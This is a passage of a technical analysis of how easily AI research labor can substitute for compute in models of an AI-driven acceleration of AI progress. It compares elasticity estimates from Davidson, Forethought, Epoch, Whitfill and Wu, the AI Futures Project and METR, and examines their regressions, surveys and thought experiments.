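X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and research effort is T · X. The median estimate of ρ in this equation is −0.155, or σ = 0.87. It comes from people's judgments about hypothetical labs, such as one with unlimited coders or one with a tenth of the compute.

The task-level ρ of −2 in the first step is much stricter than Davidson's −0.5. If AI could do 90% of coding tasks and its labor on them were unlimited, Davidson's value would let total output rise 1,000-fold. With ρ = −2, the exponent in the formula for the maximum gain is 1.5, so coding labor would rise at most 32-fold, which the second step reduces to 5.6-fold. The AI Futures Project expects full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, in significant part because it expects smaller speed-ups before that point. A strict task-level ρ tends to make those speed-ups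 smaller.

METR (2026), a July note on how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic, uses the same kind of function with only two tasks, coding and everything else. It assumes that coding takes half of a researcher's time, roughly the median of the values people told its author were reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 2.8 (the square root of 8) under Cobb-Douglas, and by a factor of 1.8 with ρ = −1. The note tests a range of values because nobody knows whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. Compute is not an input, so none of these values can serve as the elasticity between labor and compute.

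In the AI Futures Project's third step, ρ = −0.155 puts the ceiling at 88 if α is 0.5 and K is 1. That is much higher than the sceptics' 5.7, but the model approaches it very slowly. A thousandfold increase in coding labor raises throughput only 4.5-fold, slightly less than in the sceptics' function, and a millionfold increase raises it 13-fold. The main reason for the slow rise is the square root in the second step. Without it, a thousandfold increase would raise throughput 13-fold. Comparing the two models by ρ alone would therefore wrongly suggest that throughput grows much faster in the AI Futures Project's model over the first thousandfold increase in labor.

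Doubling compute also does less in this model, raising the ceiling by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.6, instead of 2. The model fixes the percentages of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coders, so a simulated lab cannot move chips from coders to experiments once coders are plentiful.

The two values of ρ also measure different things. The sceptics count all the thinking that goes into research as labor. In the AI Futures Project's model, labor in the CES function is only coding, and judgment about which experiments to run is part of T, outside the function. One would expect coders alone to make up for missing compute less well than coders and strategists together. Yet the AI Futures Project's ρ is closer to zero, which suggests that the disagreement about substitution is larger than the gap between the two values.

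The model measures taste on a scale where the median human researcher at a company has 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste rises by a fixed number of these standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, until the model's limits on taste slow it down. AIs replace the human researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. That average rises slowly at first, while AIs replace only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AIs' judgment.

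By this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as a median researcher, but nobody has observed this skill beyond the human range. A survey of 12 people gives some support for a constant multiplier per standard deviation among humans, but the sample is small and provides no evidence about an AI far above every human. Averaging may also understate the influence of the best people at a lab, who set directions for everyone else.

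Because taste (T) multiplies the whole CES function, progress can accelerate even with throughput at its ceiling, provided that taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute. The chance of this is 38% with the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the modelers. More coding labor could hardly cause an explosion by itself. With α = 0.5, 1% more coding labor initially adds 0.25% to throughput, and it adds less as labor grows. If β is 0.3 and coding labor grows in proportion to software, that is too little for acceleration even at the start. Whether this model produces an explosion therefore depends mostly on how fast AI taste improves, and much less on ρ.

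### What stays constant during a run

None of these models lets substitution between research labor and compute become easier during a takeoff. The Cobb-Douglas form fixes ρ at 0. The sceptics' calculation uses one value throughout. Whitfill and Wu estimate one σ for each definition of compute and apply it to a future in which labor is far more abundant. The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Project's model have explicit substitution parameters but keep them constant within a run.

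In the AI Futures Project's model, σ between raw compute and labor varies slightly because the model raises the two inputs to different powers (0.65 and 0.5) before applying ρ. With α = 0.5, σ starts at 0.919 when K and L are both 1 and approaches 0.928 as coding labor outgrows compute. This change is too small to matter, and it doesn't represent labs learning to do research with fewer chips.

Drawing ρ at random for each run still keeps it fixed within that run. If half of the runs use −0.4 and half use −0.1, compute is a tight constraint throughout the first group and a loose one throughout the second. No run shows a lab whose ρ rises gradually from −0.4 to −0.1. Averaging the runs doesn't show this either, because ρ is constant in each of them.

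Other variables change over time, and some can capture the effect of easier substitution. The clearest example is taste (T) in the AI Futures Project's model. If superhuman researchers learn the same thing from experiments that use less compute, that gain could be modeled as a higher T while ρ stays at −0.155. Also raising ρ for the same reason would count the gain twice.

The fourth column of the table shows each model's gain when labor rises a thousandfold while compute and skill stay fixed. The calculations use α = 0.5 for every model except Kwa's, which has its own weights. The results range from no gain to about 330-fold, and both extremes come from Whitfill and Wu's two definitions of compute.

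| Model | How compute and labor combine in research | Value | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023), Davidson | CES over tasks, with physical compute for experiments in software research | ρ = −0.5 between cognitive tasks; the summary gives none for experiments | No value to test | Constant |
| *GATE* (2025) | Through returns to R&D investment | Users set complementarity between AI and human inputs | Does not apply | Does not apply |
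| Forethought's first paper; Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = 0 | 31.6 | Constant |
| Sceptics quoted by Forethought (2025) | CES | ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | Constant |
| Whitfill and Wu (2025), raw compute | CES | σ = 2.6 | About 330 | Constant |
| Whitfill and Wu (2025), near-frontier experiments | CES | σ not distinguishable from 0 | 1 | Constant |
| *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* | Powers of compute and labor, multiplied | ρ = 0 | Depends on the exponent on labor | Constant, though one of the returns may fall |
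| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | CES of coding labor^0.5 and experiment compute^0.65, times taste | ρ = −0.155; ρ = −2 between coding tasks | 4.5 | ρ constant; σ between raw inputs drifts from 0.919 toward 0.928 |
| Kwa (February 2026) | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = 0, labor share 0.12 to 0.35 | 2.3 to 11.2 | Constant |

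## Estimating the elasticity from economic data

The sceptics at Epoch AI who proposed ρ = −0.4 took the value from data on American factories. Later in 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using data on the inputs that AI labs buy and the prices they pay.

### A value borrowed from factories

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) used data on individual plants to estimate the elasticity at about 0.7 for US manufacturing, and found that it had been stable since 1970. When wages rise, each plant can replace some workers with machines. Costs also rise less at plants that already rely on machines, so those plants gain business from the others. The elasticity for the whole sector combines both effects.

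A σ of 0.7 converts to a ρ of −0.43, which Forethought rounds to −0.4. Epoch AI's researchers cited the 0.7 estimate as one example of how inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. When Oberfield and Raval published the paper in *Econometrica* in 2021, they put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970, which supports Epoch's point more strongly. With α = 0.5, that range puts the ceiling on research speed between 2 and 5. The 2014 version found substantially higher elasticities in less-developed countries, so the value varies considerably even within manufacturing.

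Forethought gives a wider range for economic estimates of ρ, from −1.2 to −0.15, but introduces it with "I'm told" and names no studies. With α = 0.5, this range puts the ceiling anywhere from 1.8 to about 100, so a modeler can learn little from it except that the estimates are all negative.

A modeler who borrows an estimate of σ still has to choose α. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that AI labs spend 59% to 75% of their research money on compute, and they use 0.67 as their central value for α. With that value and ρ = −0.43, the ceiling is 2.5 instead of 5.

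One of Forethought's objections to all such borrowing is that it extrapolates too far. In a typical study, the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a takeoff model must cover increases of a thousandfold or more. With α = 0.5 and capital fixed, doubling labor raises output by 38% if ρ = −0.4 and by 41% if ρ = 0. But after a thousandfold increase in labor, output is more than six times as high with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.4.

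Economists can estimate σ from prices instead of trying to detect that three-point difference in output. If σ is 0.7, wages must rise 2.7-fold relative to the cost of capital before a factory doubles its capital per worker, whereas if σ is 1, they need only double. Economists can therefore measure σ near the present mix of inputs, but they have to assume that it stays the same at a mix a thousand times richer in labor. That assumption is built into the CES formula, which they use largely because it is convenient. Substitution that far outside the data could be easier or harder than the formula implies.

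Other objections suggest that σ is higher for AI research. Forethought notes that such data contain no smarter or faster workers, and argues that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of running an experiment at a smaller scale. These are good reasons to expect a different value in AI research, but they don't determine what that value is.

### Deriving the regression

Suppose a lab wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. It pays w for a unit of labor and r for a unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on labor, since otherwise the lab could get more effort for the same money by moving a dollar from one to the other.

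In the CES function, one more unit of compute adds αK^(ρ−1) · Y^(1−ρ) to research effort, and one more unit of labor adds (1−α)L^(ρ−1) · Y^(1−ρ). The ratio of these two gains must equal the ratio of the prices. Y cancels, which leaves

(α/(1−α)) · (K/L)^(ρ−1) = r/w

Solving for K/L, replacing 1/(1−ρ) with σ and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(α/(1−α)) + σ ln(w/r)

This equation describes a straight line with slope σ when the logarithm of compute per worker is plotted against the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require measuring research output.

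Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though the years they list for each lab add up to 25. They gave each lab its own intercept (a firm fixed effect) so that lasting differences between labs don't influence the slope. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, and wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using. They assumed that AI did none of the labs' research before 2025, and dropping 2024 from the data hardly changed the results.

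The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. Compute per worker had risen much faster than the relative price of labor, as would be expected if compute and labor were strong substitutes.

Their other version replaces raw compute with near-frontier experiments. If T is the compute in a lab's main training run, the price of an experiment at a set fraction of that size is proportional to r · T. Putting experiments and their price through the same derivation gives

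ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T

Adding training compute to the regression as the only new term lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors.

### Why one control reverses the answer

The same history can support both results. In an example with invented numbers, wages double and the price of a computing operation falls to a tenth, so labor becomes 20 times as expensive relative to compute. Over the same period, a lab's staff grows tenfold, while its research compute and the size of its training runs both grow 10,000-fold.

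| | Raw operations | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per worker | Up 1,000-fold | Down 10-fold |
| Price relative to wages | Down 20-fold | Up 500-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.3 | 0.37 |

In both columns, the lab's compute bill has grown 1,000-fold and its wage bill 20-fold, so spending has shifted toward compute. In the first column, compute became cheap, and spending shifts toward the cheaper input when the two are substitutes. In the second, compute became expensive, and spending shifts toward the more expensive input when the two are complements, because the lab can't do without it.

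A σ below zero would mean that labs buy more experiments per worker when experiments become more expensive relative to labor, which no cost-minimizing lab would do. In the CES function, a σ of −0.10 requires ρ to be about 11, and once ρ is above 1, the cheapest way to do research is to buy only one of the two inputs. A regression can still produce a negative slope because the fitting procedure doesn't rule it out. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, which includes perfect complements and, barely, the factory value, but excludes Cobb-Douglas. Even this interval may be too narrow, since standard errors tend to be unreliable with only four firms.

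The near-frontier regression has a more basic flaw. Whitfill and Wu set K to one third of T for every lab and year, so the left side of the equation, ln(K/L), is just ln T − ln L plus a constant. Because ln T is also a control on the right, the regression provides no information about research compute. It is equivalent to regressing headcount on relative prices and training compute, with the sign reversed. It shows that, at a given scale of training, labs did not employ fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. It does not show how labs adjust the number of experiments they run, which is what σ is supposed to measure.

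Perfect complementarity also fits badly with the labs' hiring. If the ratio of research to training compute stayed constant, so did the number of near-frontier experiments. Labs that needed a fixed number of researchers per experiment would then have hired no more of them. But Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the same dataset, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024.

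Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against their raw-compute version, which is that if it were correct, adding training compute as a control should not have changed σ. But when research compute is by construction a third of training compute, the control is a component of the variable it is supposed to explain. Any error in the training figures would then shift weight onto the control, even if the raw-compute version were right.

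### How good the data are

Epoch AI lists the 2024 spending behind the one-to-three ratio as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over multiple years. It notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Much of the "training" money evidently paid for something other than the models OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

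By these estimates, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents because they applied the ratio to the compute of released models. The comparison isn't exact, since Denain and Wu count dollars, and labs tend to use chips less efficiently in experiments than in final runs.

An error of this kind doesn't bias the estimate if it is the same every year, because the intercept absorbs it, but a ratio that drifts does. In the example above, if research compute had grown ten times as much as training compute over the period, the implied σ for near-frontier experiments would drop from 0.37 to 0. If research compute had grown only a tenth as much, σ would be 0.74. Denain and Wu suggest that the ratio might drift because labs behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some of the exploration, so a lab that catches up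 would need to spend more on experiments.

Two other weaknesses could bias the raw-compute estimate in opposite directions. The headcounts include product and operations staff, so if those grew faster than research staff, compute per researcher rose more than measured and the estimate of σ is too low. The estimate also treats salary as a constant 40% of total pay, so if stock has become a larger share, labor costs rose more than measured and the estimate is too high. The derivation also assumes that labs pay market prices and can freely choose their mix of compute and labor each year, which is doubtful for companies that get compute through partnerships and are limited in how fast they can hire.

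Whitfill and Wu ran several checks, and the table gives the estimates of σ with standard errors in parentheses.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
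| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor cost | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but a σ of 0.89 makes raw compute and labor complements. The estimate from 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1 or below.

The most likely reason for recalculating compute prices is that better algorithms let each dollar of compute do more. In that case, the amount of compute needs the same correction, because the lab also has more effective compute per worker. If software improves 100-fold in the example above, correcting only the price lowers σ from 2.3 to 0.91, while correcting both the price and the amount lowers it to 1.5. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that compute and labor are complements.

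### The argument from a decade of growth

A simpler argument for easy substitution doesn't require a regression. Compute has grown far more than research labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which compounds to about 100-million-fold in 12 years. If research compute grew that much while frontier research labor grew 3,000-fold (probably a high estimate), then with a ρ of −0.4, compute would by now be so abundant that adding more would hardly help.

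That prediction also implies that a cost-minimizing lab that started with half its research spending on compute would now spend about 1.5% on it. Compute made up 59% of OpenAI's reported research spending in 2024.

Growth in quantities is evidence about σ only when compared with the change in prices, which is why a regression is needed. Compute became much cheaper while wages rose, so labs would have bought more compute per worker even if the two were poor substitutes. But the price changes are too small to make a σ of 0.7 for raw compute fit the example, where compute per worker rises about 33,000-fold. With σ = 0.7, wages would have to rise roughly three-million-fold relative to the price of compute, and nothing close to that has happened.

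Someone who believes σ is low therefore has to accept that each operation of compute became less useful for research as models grew. The near-frontier version makes this assumption, because a near-frontier experiment takes more operations as models grow.

### Substitution or a change in technology

The usefulness of compute can be written into the regression directly. Let B be how much research an operation of compute can do relative to an hour of labor. Better algorithms raise B, and a need for larger experiments lowers it. The cost-minimizing mix becomes

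ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ−1) ln B

Nobody observes B, so if relative prices and B both follow steady trends, the data provide only one trend, in compute per worker, from which to estimate two unknowns, σ and the growth of B. A modeler can pick almost any growth rate for B and find a σ that fits. The table shows such combinations for the earlier example, in which compute per worker rises 1,000-fold and relative wages rise 20-fold.

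| Assumed change in B | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Rises 100-fold | 1.5 |
| No change | 2.3 |
| Falls 10-fold | 6.6 |
| Falls 100-fold | −1.4 |
| Falls 10,000-fold | 0.37 |
| Falls a million-fold | 0.64 |

The two regressions correspond to two rows of this table. Using raw compute means assuming that B stays constant, while using near-frontier experiments means assuming that B falls in proportion to the size of training runs. Most of the gap between the two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, comes from this difference. In the example, any fall in B between 20-fold and 1,000-fold implies a negative σ, which is impossible, so a negative estimate can be a sign that the assumed change in B is wrong.

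A better estimate of the elasticity would require price variation unrelated to technology, which more years of the same trends would not provide. Oberfield and Raval avoid this problem by comparing many plants at one point in time, and their 2014 version makes no assumption about how technology evolved. Four AI labs that rent similar chips and compete for the same researchers offer very little such variation.

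Whitfill and Wu's last check uses only the part of the wage-to-compute price ratio that local wages for skilled workers can predict. They reason that those wages affect a lab's mix of inputs only through its costs. But local wages also trend upward, along with everything else in the data. In the near-frontier version, local wages are also a borderline predictor of the price ratio, with a test statistic of 9.9, where economists usually want at least 10.

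### Short run or long run

Forethought's note says that most economic estimates cover short periods, such as the effect of extra labor on next year's output, and that estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution. The 0.7 estimate for manufacturing probably reflects some longer-run substitution, because plants in a cross-section have often had years to adjust to their costs, and the sector-wide elasticity includes business moving between plants. But it covers only production methods already in use.

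It is less clear whether the AI estimates measure short-run or long-run substitution. The derivation assumes that a lab fully adjusts its mix of compute and labor every year, but the slope mostly reflects a ten-year trend, during which researchers changed their methods a great deal. The result is therefore closer to a long-run elasticity for human researchers. The value from 2020 onward is lower, as expected if substitution is harder over shorter periods, but with 16 observations the difference could easily be noise.

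The lab data are better than factory data in one respect, because compute per worker has changed by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in labor might therefore only return a lab to a ratio it has had before. But the labs reached today's ratio over a decade, as compute became cheap. Neither dataset includes a sudden, large increase in labor with compute fixed, so modelers can't use either one to estimate what σ would be in the first weeks of a takeoff or how quickly it would change.

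### What has been tried since

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still listed the 2025 estimate as the only one for AI research and called its findings inconclusive. In October, Tadepalli cited that estimate only for the possibility that compute and labor are strong complements, and left compute's several roles in research to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a modeler can use spending shares to help estimate how strong the feedback loop is today, without knowing the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a lab that minimizes costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. σ determines how fast the loop weakens as labor outgrows compute.

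To measure the elasticity, they propose that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute. Randomizing would remove the correlation with technology that makes the historical data unreliable. This is expensive with human researchers, so they suggest varying AI labor instead, which would also make it practical to test a much wider range of labor-to-compute ratios. Ho and Whitfill likewise suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much software innovation each achieves. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, although only a few companies have enough compute to do this at the frontier. Randomized trials within a lab would not fully capture the effect of a lab-wide compute shortage, because a team with little compute could still learn from the experiments of better-supplied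 teams.

The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is too small a change to estimate the elasticity this way. With α = 0.5, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 41% if ρ = 0 and by 38% if ρ = −0.4, and no manager can answer precisely enough to distinguish the two. With 100 times the researchers, the difference would be easy to see, since research effort would rise 10-fold if ρ = 0 and 3.9-fold if ρ = −0.4, but managers would be guessing because nobody has ever run such a lab.

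## Setting the elasticity by asking how fast unlimited labor could go

Nobody has run a lab with unlimited researchers and today's chips, but some modelers set ρ by imagining one. They judge how much faster its research would go, then find the ρ whose ceiling matches that judgment. The method has four steps:

1. Take today's lab as the normalization point, so that K, L and research speed all equal 1.
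2. Choose α, the weight of compute at that point.
3. Judge M, the number of times faster research would go if labor became unlimited and compute stayed the same.
4. Set the ceiling formula equal to M and solve for ρ.

The formula is M = α^(1/ρ), and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ρ = ln α / ln M

If α = 0.5 and M = 10, then ρ = −0.693 / 2.303 = −0.30, so σ = 0.77. With the same α, an M of 30 gives ρ = −0.20, and an M of 100 gives ρ = −0.15.

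M has to describe research speed at today's level of software, because β already covers the effect of ideas getting harder to find. "Unlimited" labor also can't be taken quite literally. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks points out that infinitely many AIs could replace experiments altogether by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is hopeless in practice, but it makes M infinite if labor is literally unlimited. To be useful, the question has to be about a very large amount of labor instead.

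### Davidson's case for a maximum above ten

In the note, Davidson imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving at a lab today. They could design experiments much better, run them at smaller scales, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every part of the software and have far better ideas for algorithms. Davidson finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and doubts the speed-up would be less than 30-fold. With α = 0.5, those thresholds correspond to ρ = −0.3 and ρ = −0.2. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

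The argument about maximum speed sets only the lower end of that range. The upper end rests only on Davidson's view that the ρ = 0 in Forethought's earlier paper was probably a bit too high. The range is wider than it looks, since the ceiling on speed is 32 at one end, 1,024 in the middle and infinite at the other. Davidson's forecast is correspondingly wide. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will at some point raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

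The threshold of 10 comes from Davidson's thinking and conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic can accept the method but choose a lower number. Someone who thinks that even superintelligent researchers would make today's lab only five times as fast should use ρ = −0.43, which is also the value for American factories. Davidson calls this a viable position that seems worth exploring.

### What five researchers expected

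Some AI researchers expect a low maximum. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each one to imagine the starting point of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where AI copies with the same skills as the staff supply 900 times the labor. The copies had their own chips, and the company's other compute kept growing as usual. The interviewers asked how quickly the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years.

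The ceiling formula assumes unlimited labor, so it doesn't apply directly to 900 times the labor. But one can set L = 900 in the full CES function and try values of ρ until the output matches each answer. The table does this with α = 0.5, using the shortest period for which each researcher gave a number.

| Researcher | Answer | Speed-up | ρ | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 | 1.5 | −1.7 | 1.5 |
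| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.56 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | −0.07 | About 18,000 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10 | −0.20 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 | −0.62 | 3.1 |

Three of the five answers imply a ceiling well below the 10 that Davidson considers a minimum. Researcher 3's answer implies a ceiling in the thousands, because a 20-fold speed-up from 900 times the labor is not far below the 30-fold speed-up that Cobb-Douglas would give.

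The researchers disagreed about the same things Davidson lists. One said that choosing experiments almost optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so better choices could bring enormous gains. Small experiments mostly take coding time, which AI would reduce, but some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

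Adding up the gains piece by piece doesn't settle the matter either. Researcher 1 estimated the gains from eliminating bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales and allocating resources better. Multiplied together, they come to 1.9. Researcher 3's estimates for the same four items multiply to at least 400, twenty times that researcher's own overall figure. (The gains surely overlap, so the products are too high.)

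The table probably makes compute look like a tighter bottleneck than the researchers meant. They were estimating progress in AI capabilities, part of which comes from bigger training runs that the extra labor does not speed up. If half of normal progress comes from those runs, Researcher 5's threefold speed-up requires software research to go five times as fast, which raises ρ from −0.62 to −0.39. Researcher 3's estimate would require software research to go 39 times as fast, which is more than Cobb-Douglas allows.

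Long periods also distort the answers. Researcher 4 expected a 10-fold speed-up over 3 years of progress but only about a 3-fold speed-up over 10 years. The speed-up can fall like this even if no bottleneck is tightening. Suppose growing compute raises research effort by 35% a year with or without the AIs, and the AIs multiply effort by a constant 12. The company then makes 3 years of progress in about 0.4 years, and 10 years of progress in 3.2, because it finishes before most of the 10 years' new chips arrive. Researcher 3's answer about 60 years is hard to interpret for the same reason.

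The median is weak evidence because it comes from only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks. Forethought says the group best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress, which makes the low answers more striking.

Skill explains part of the gap between these answers and Davidson's, because the copies in the interviews were no better than the people they replaced, while Davidson's imaginary researchers are superintelligent. A modeler who already has a separate term for skill should not take M from Davidson's version of the question. Suppose that better researchers alone would make a lab 6 times as fast, and that unlimited ordinary researchers would make it 5 times as fast. Together, the two would make it 30 times as fast, which converts to ρ = −0.20. But if the skill term already supplies the factor of 6, the CES function should supply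 only the factor of 5, which converts to ρ = −0.43.

### The answer also depends on the compute weight

Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ holds only for α = 0.5. At α = 0.7, a ρ of −0.2 gives an M of only about 6, which is lower than Davidson finds plausible, and a ρ of −0.4 gives 2.4. A modeler who prefers a different α should keep Davidson's judgment about M and re-solve for ρ. With α = 0.67, Ho and Whitfill's central guess from lab spending, an M of 30 gives ρ = −0.12 and an M of 10 gives ρ = −0.17.

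A judgment about unlimited labor gives one equation for two unknowns, so a modeler needs either outside evidence about α or another question. The AI Futures Model uses another question: how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. If the slower lab would run at a fraction d of today's speed, then

α = M^ρ

d = [α · 0.1^ρ + 1 − α]^(1/ρ)

Someone might believe that unlimited labor would make research 20 times as fast, and that having only a tenth of the compute would make it a quarter as fast. Trying ρ = −0.2 gives α = 20^−0.2 = 0.55. The bracket is then 0.55 × 1.58 + 0.45 = 1.32, and raising that to the power −5 gives 0.25, so ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.55 fit both beliefs. The table keeps M at 20 and varies the estimated speed with a tenth of the compute.

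| Speed with a tenth of the compute | ρ | α | Speed with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | −0.14 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| One quarter | −0.20 | 0.55 | 7.9 |
| One third | −0.32 | 0.39 | 11.9 |
| One half | −0.58 | 0.18 | 17.4 |

All four rows have the same ceiling. A thousandfold increase in labor helps most in the last row, because compute has a small weight there today and the lab gets close to its ceiling quickly. That row also has by far the most negative ρ, so comparing models by ρ alone would wrongly suggest that extra labor helps least there. When M is fixed, a ρ closer to zero means a slower approach to the same limit.

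The AI Futures Model's 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor is 2.0 to 201 times the present rate. With α = 0.5, that corresponds to a ρ between −1.0 and −0.13, a range about as wide as that of the economic estimates Davidson was trying to improve on. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on empirical data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses."

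The interval also suggests a value for α. If it is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its midpoint is about 20. With the model's median ρ of −0.155, a ceiling of 20 requires an α of 0.63. At that weight, a thousandfold increase in coding labor would raise experiment throughput only 2.9-fold, compared with 4.5-fold at α = 0.5. This reconstruction is rough because the medians of two uncertain parameters may not occur together.

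### A lab whose only computer is an abacus

A comment under the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note argues that the calculation depends on an unstated assumption that today's lab isn't already short of compute or labor. The commenter describes a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. People in that world could take ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. That is absurd, since today's labs already go much more than four times as fast as Bob. In a second example, the labs have their present staff, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. The same reasoning would imply that modern chips could barely help them.

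The absurd results come from using today's α in a lab with a very different mix of inputs. For a lab with compute K and labor L, measured relative to today's, the correct weight is

α′ = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]

If a normal lab has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5 for today's lab, Bob's α′ is 0.025, and the ceiling for Bob's lab is about 10,600 times its current speed. In the abacus world, α′ is almost exactly 1, so extra researchers would add almost nothing, while better computers would help greatly. A CES function can describe both cases if the modeler recalculates the weight.

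Davidson's reply makes the same point in terms of what labs are willing to pay for. The lab with the abacus wouldn't pay for another researcher, and Bob's employer wouldn't pay for more chips. Real labs pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to useless. Davidson therefore considers α = 0.5 roughly right. But willingness to pay for both inputs only rules out weights very near 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. One of the five interviewed researchers said that experiments were already queuing for compute, which suggests a weight above 0.5.

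The commenter makes a better argument with a less extreme example, a lab with OpenAI's resources staffed by aliens who think ten times slower and whose best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guesses that this lab would progress perhaps 10 times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a lab whose employees were all as good as the best human researchers and thought ten times faster should progress perhaps 10 times faster or more. It would be a surprising coincidence if better labor stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

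A low ρ doesn't require quite that much of a coincidence. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, a tenth of the labor makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labor makes it 2.4 times faster, so adding labor still helps, but by less and less. Labs also choose their own mix of inputs, so it isn't very surprising that both are useful at the mix they chose. Still, anyone who claims a maximum of 3 or 4 has to explain why losing so much ability would hurt a lab far more than gaining it would help. Davidson called this example probably the strongest argument against a low ρ, even when compute means near-frontier experiments.

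### Unlimited compute and the case for Cobb-Douglas

The choice between ρ = 0 and a slightly negative value has depended on the opposite thought experiment, with unlimited compute and fixed labor. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa describes asking Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't simply use Cobb-Douglas, since its plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland answered, roughly, that Cobb-Douglas implausibly gives infinite progress if compute is infinite and labor stays constant.

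Kwa doesn't find it so implausible. With infinite compute, a lab might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, it might develop in months algorithms that would take humans billions of years with today's compute.

These are very large numbers, but they are finite, and any finite maximum implies a negative ρ. In a CES function, unlimited compute raises research speed to (1−α)^(1/ρ). Call that maximum N. Since α = M^ρ and 1 − α = N^ρ, the two maximums have to satisfy

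M^ρ + N^ρ = 1

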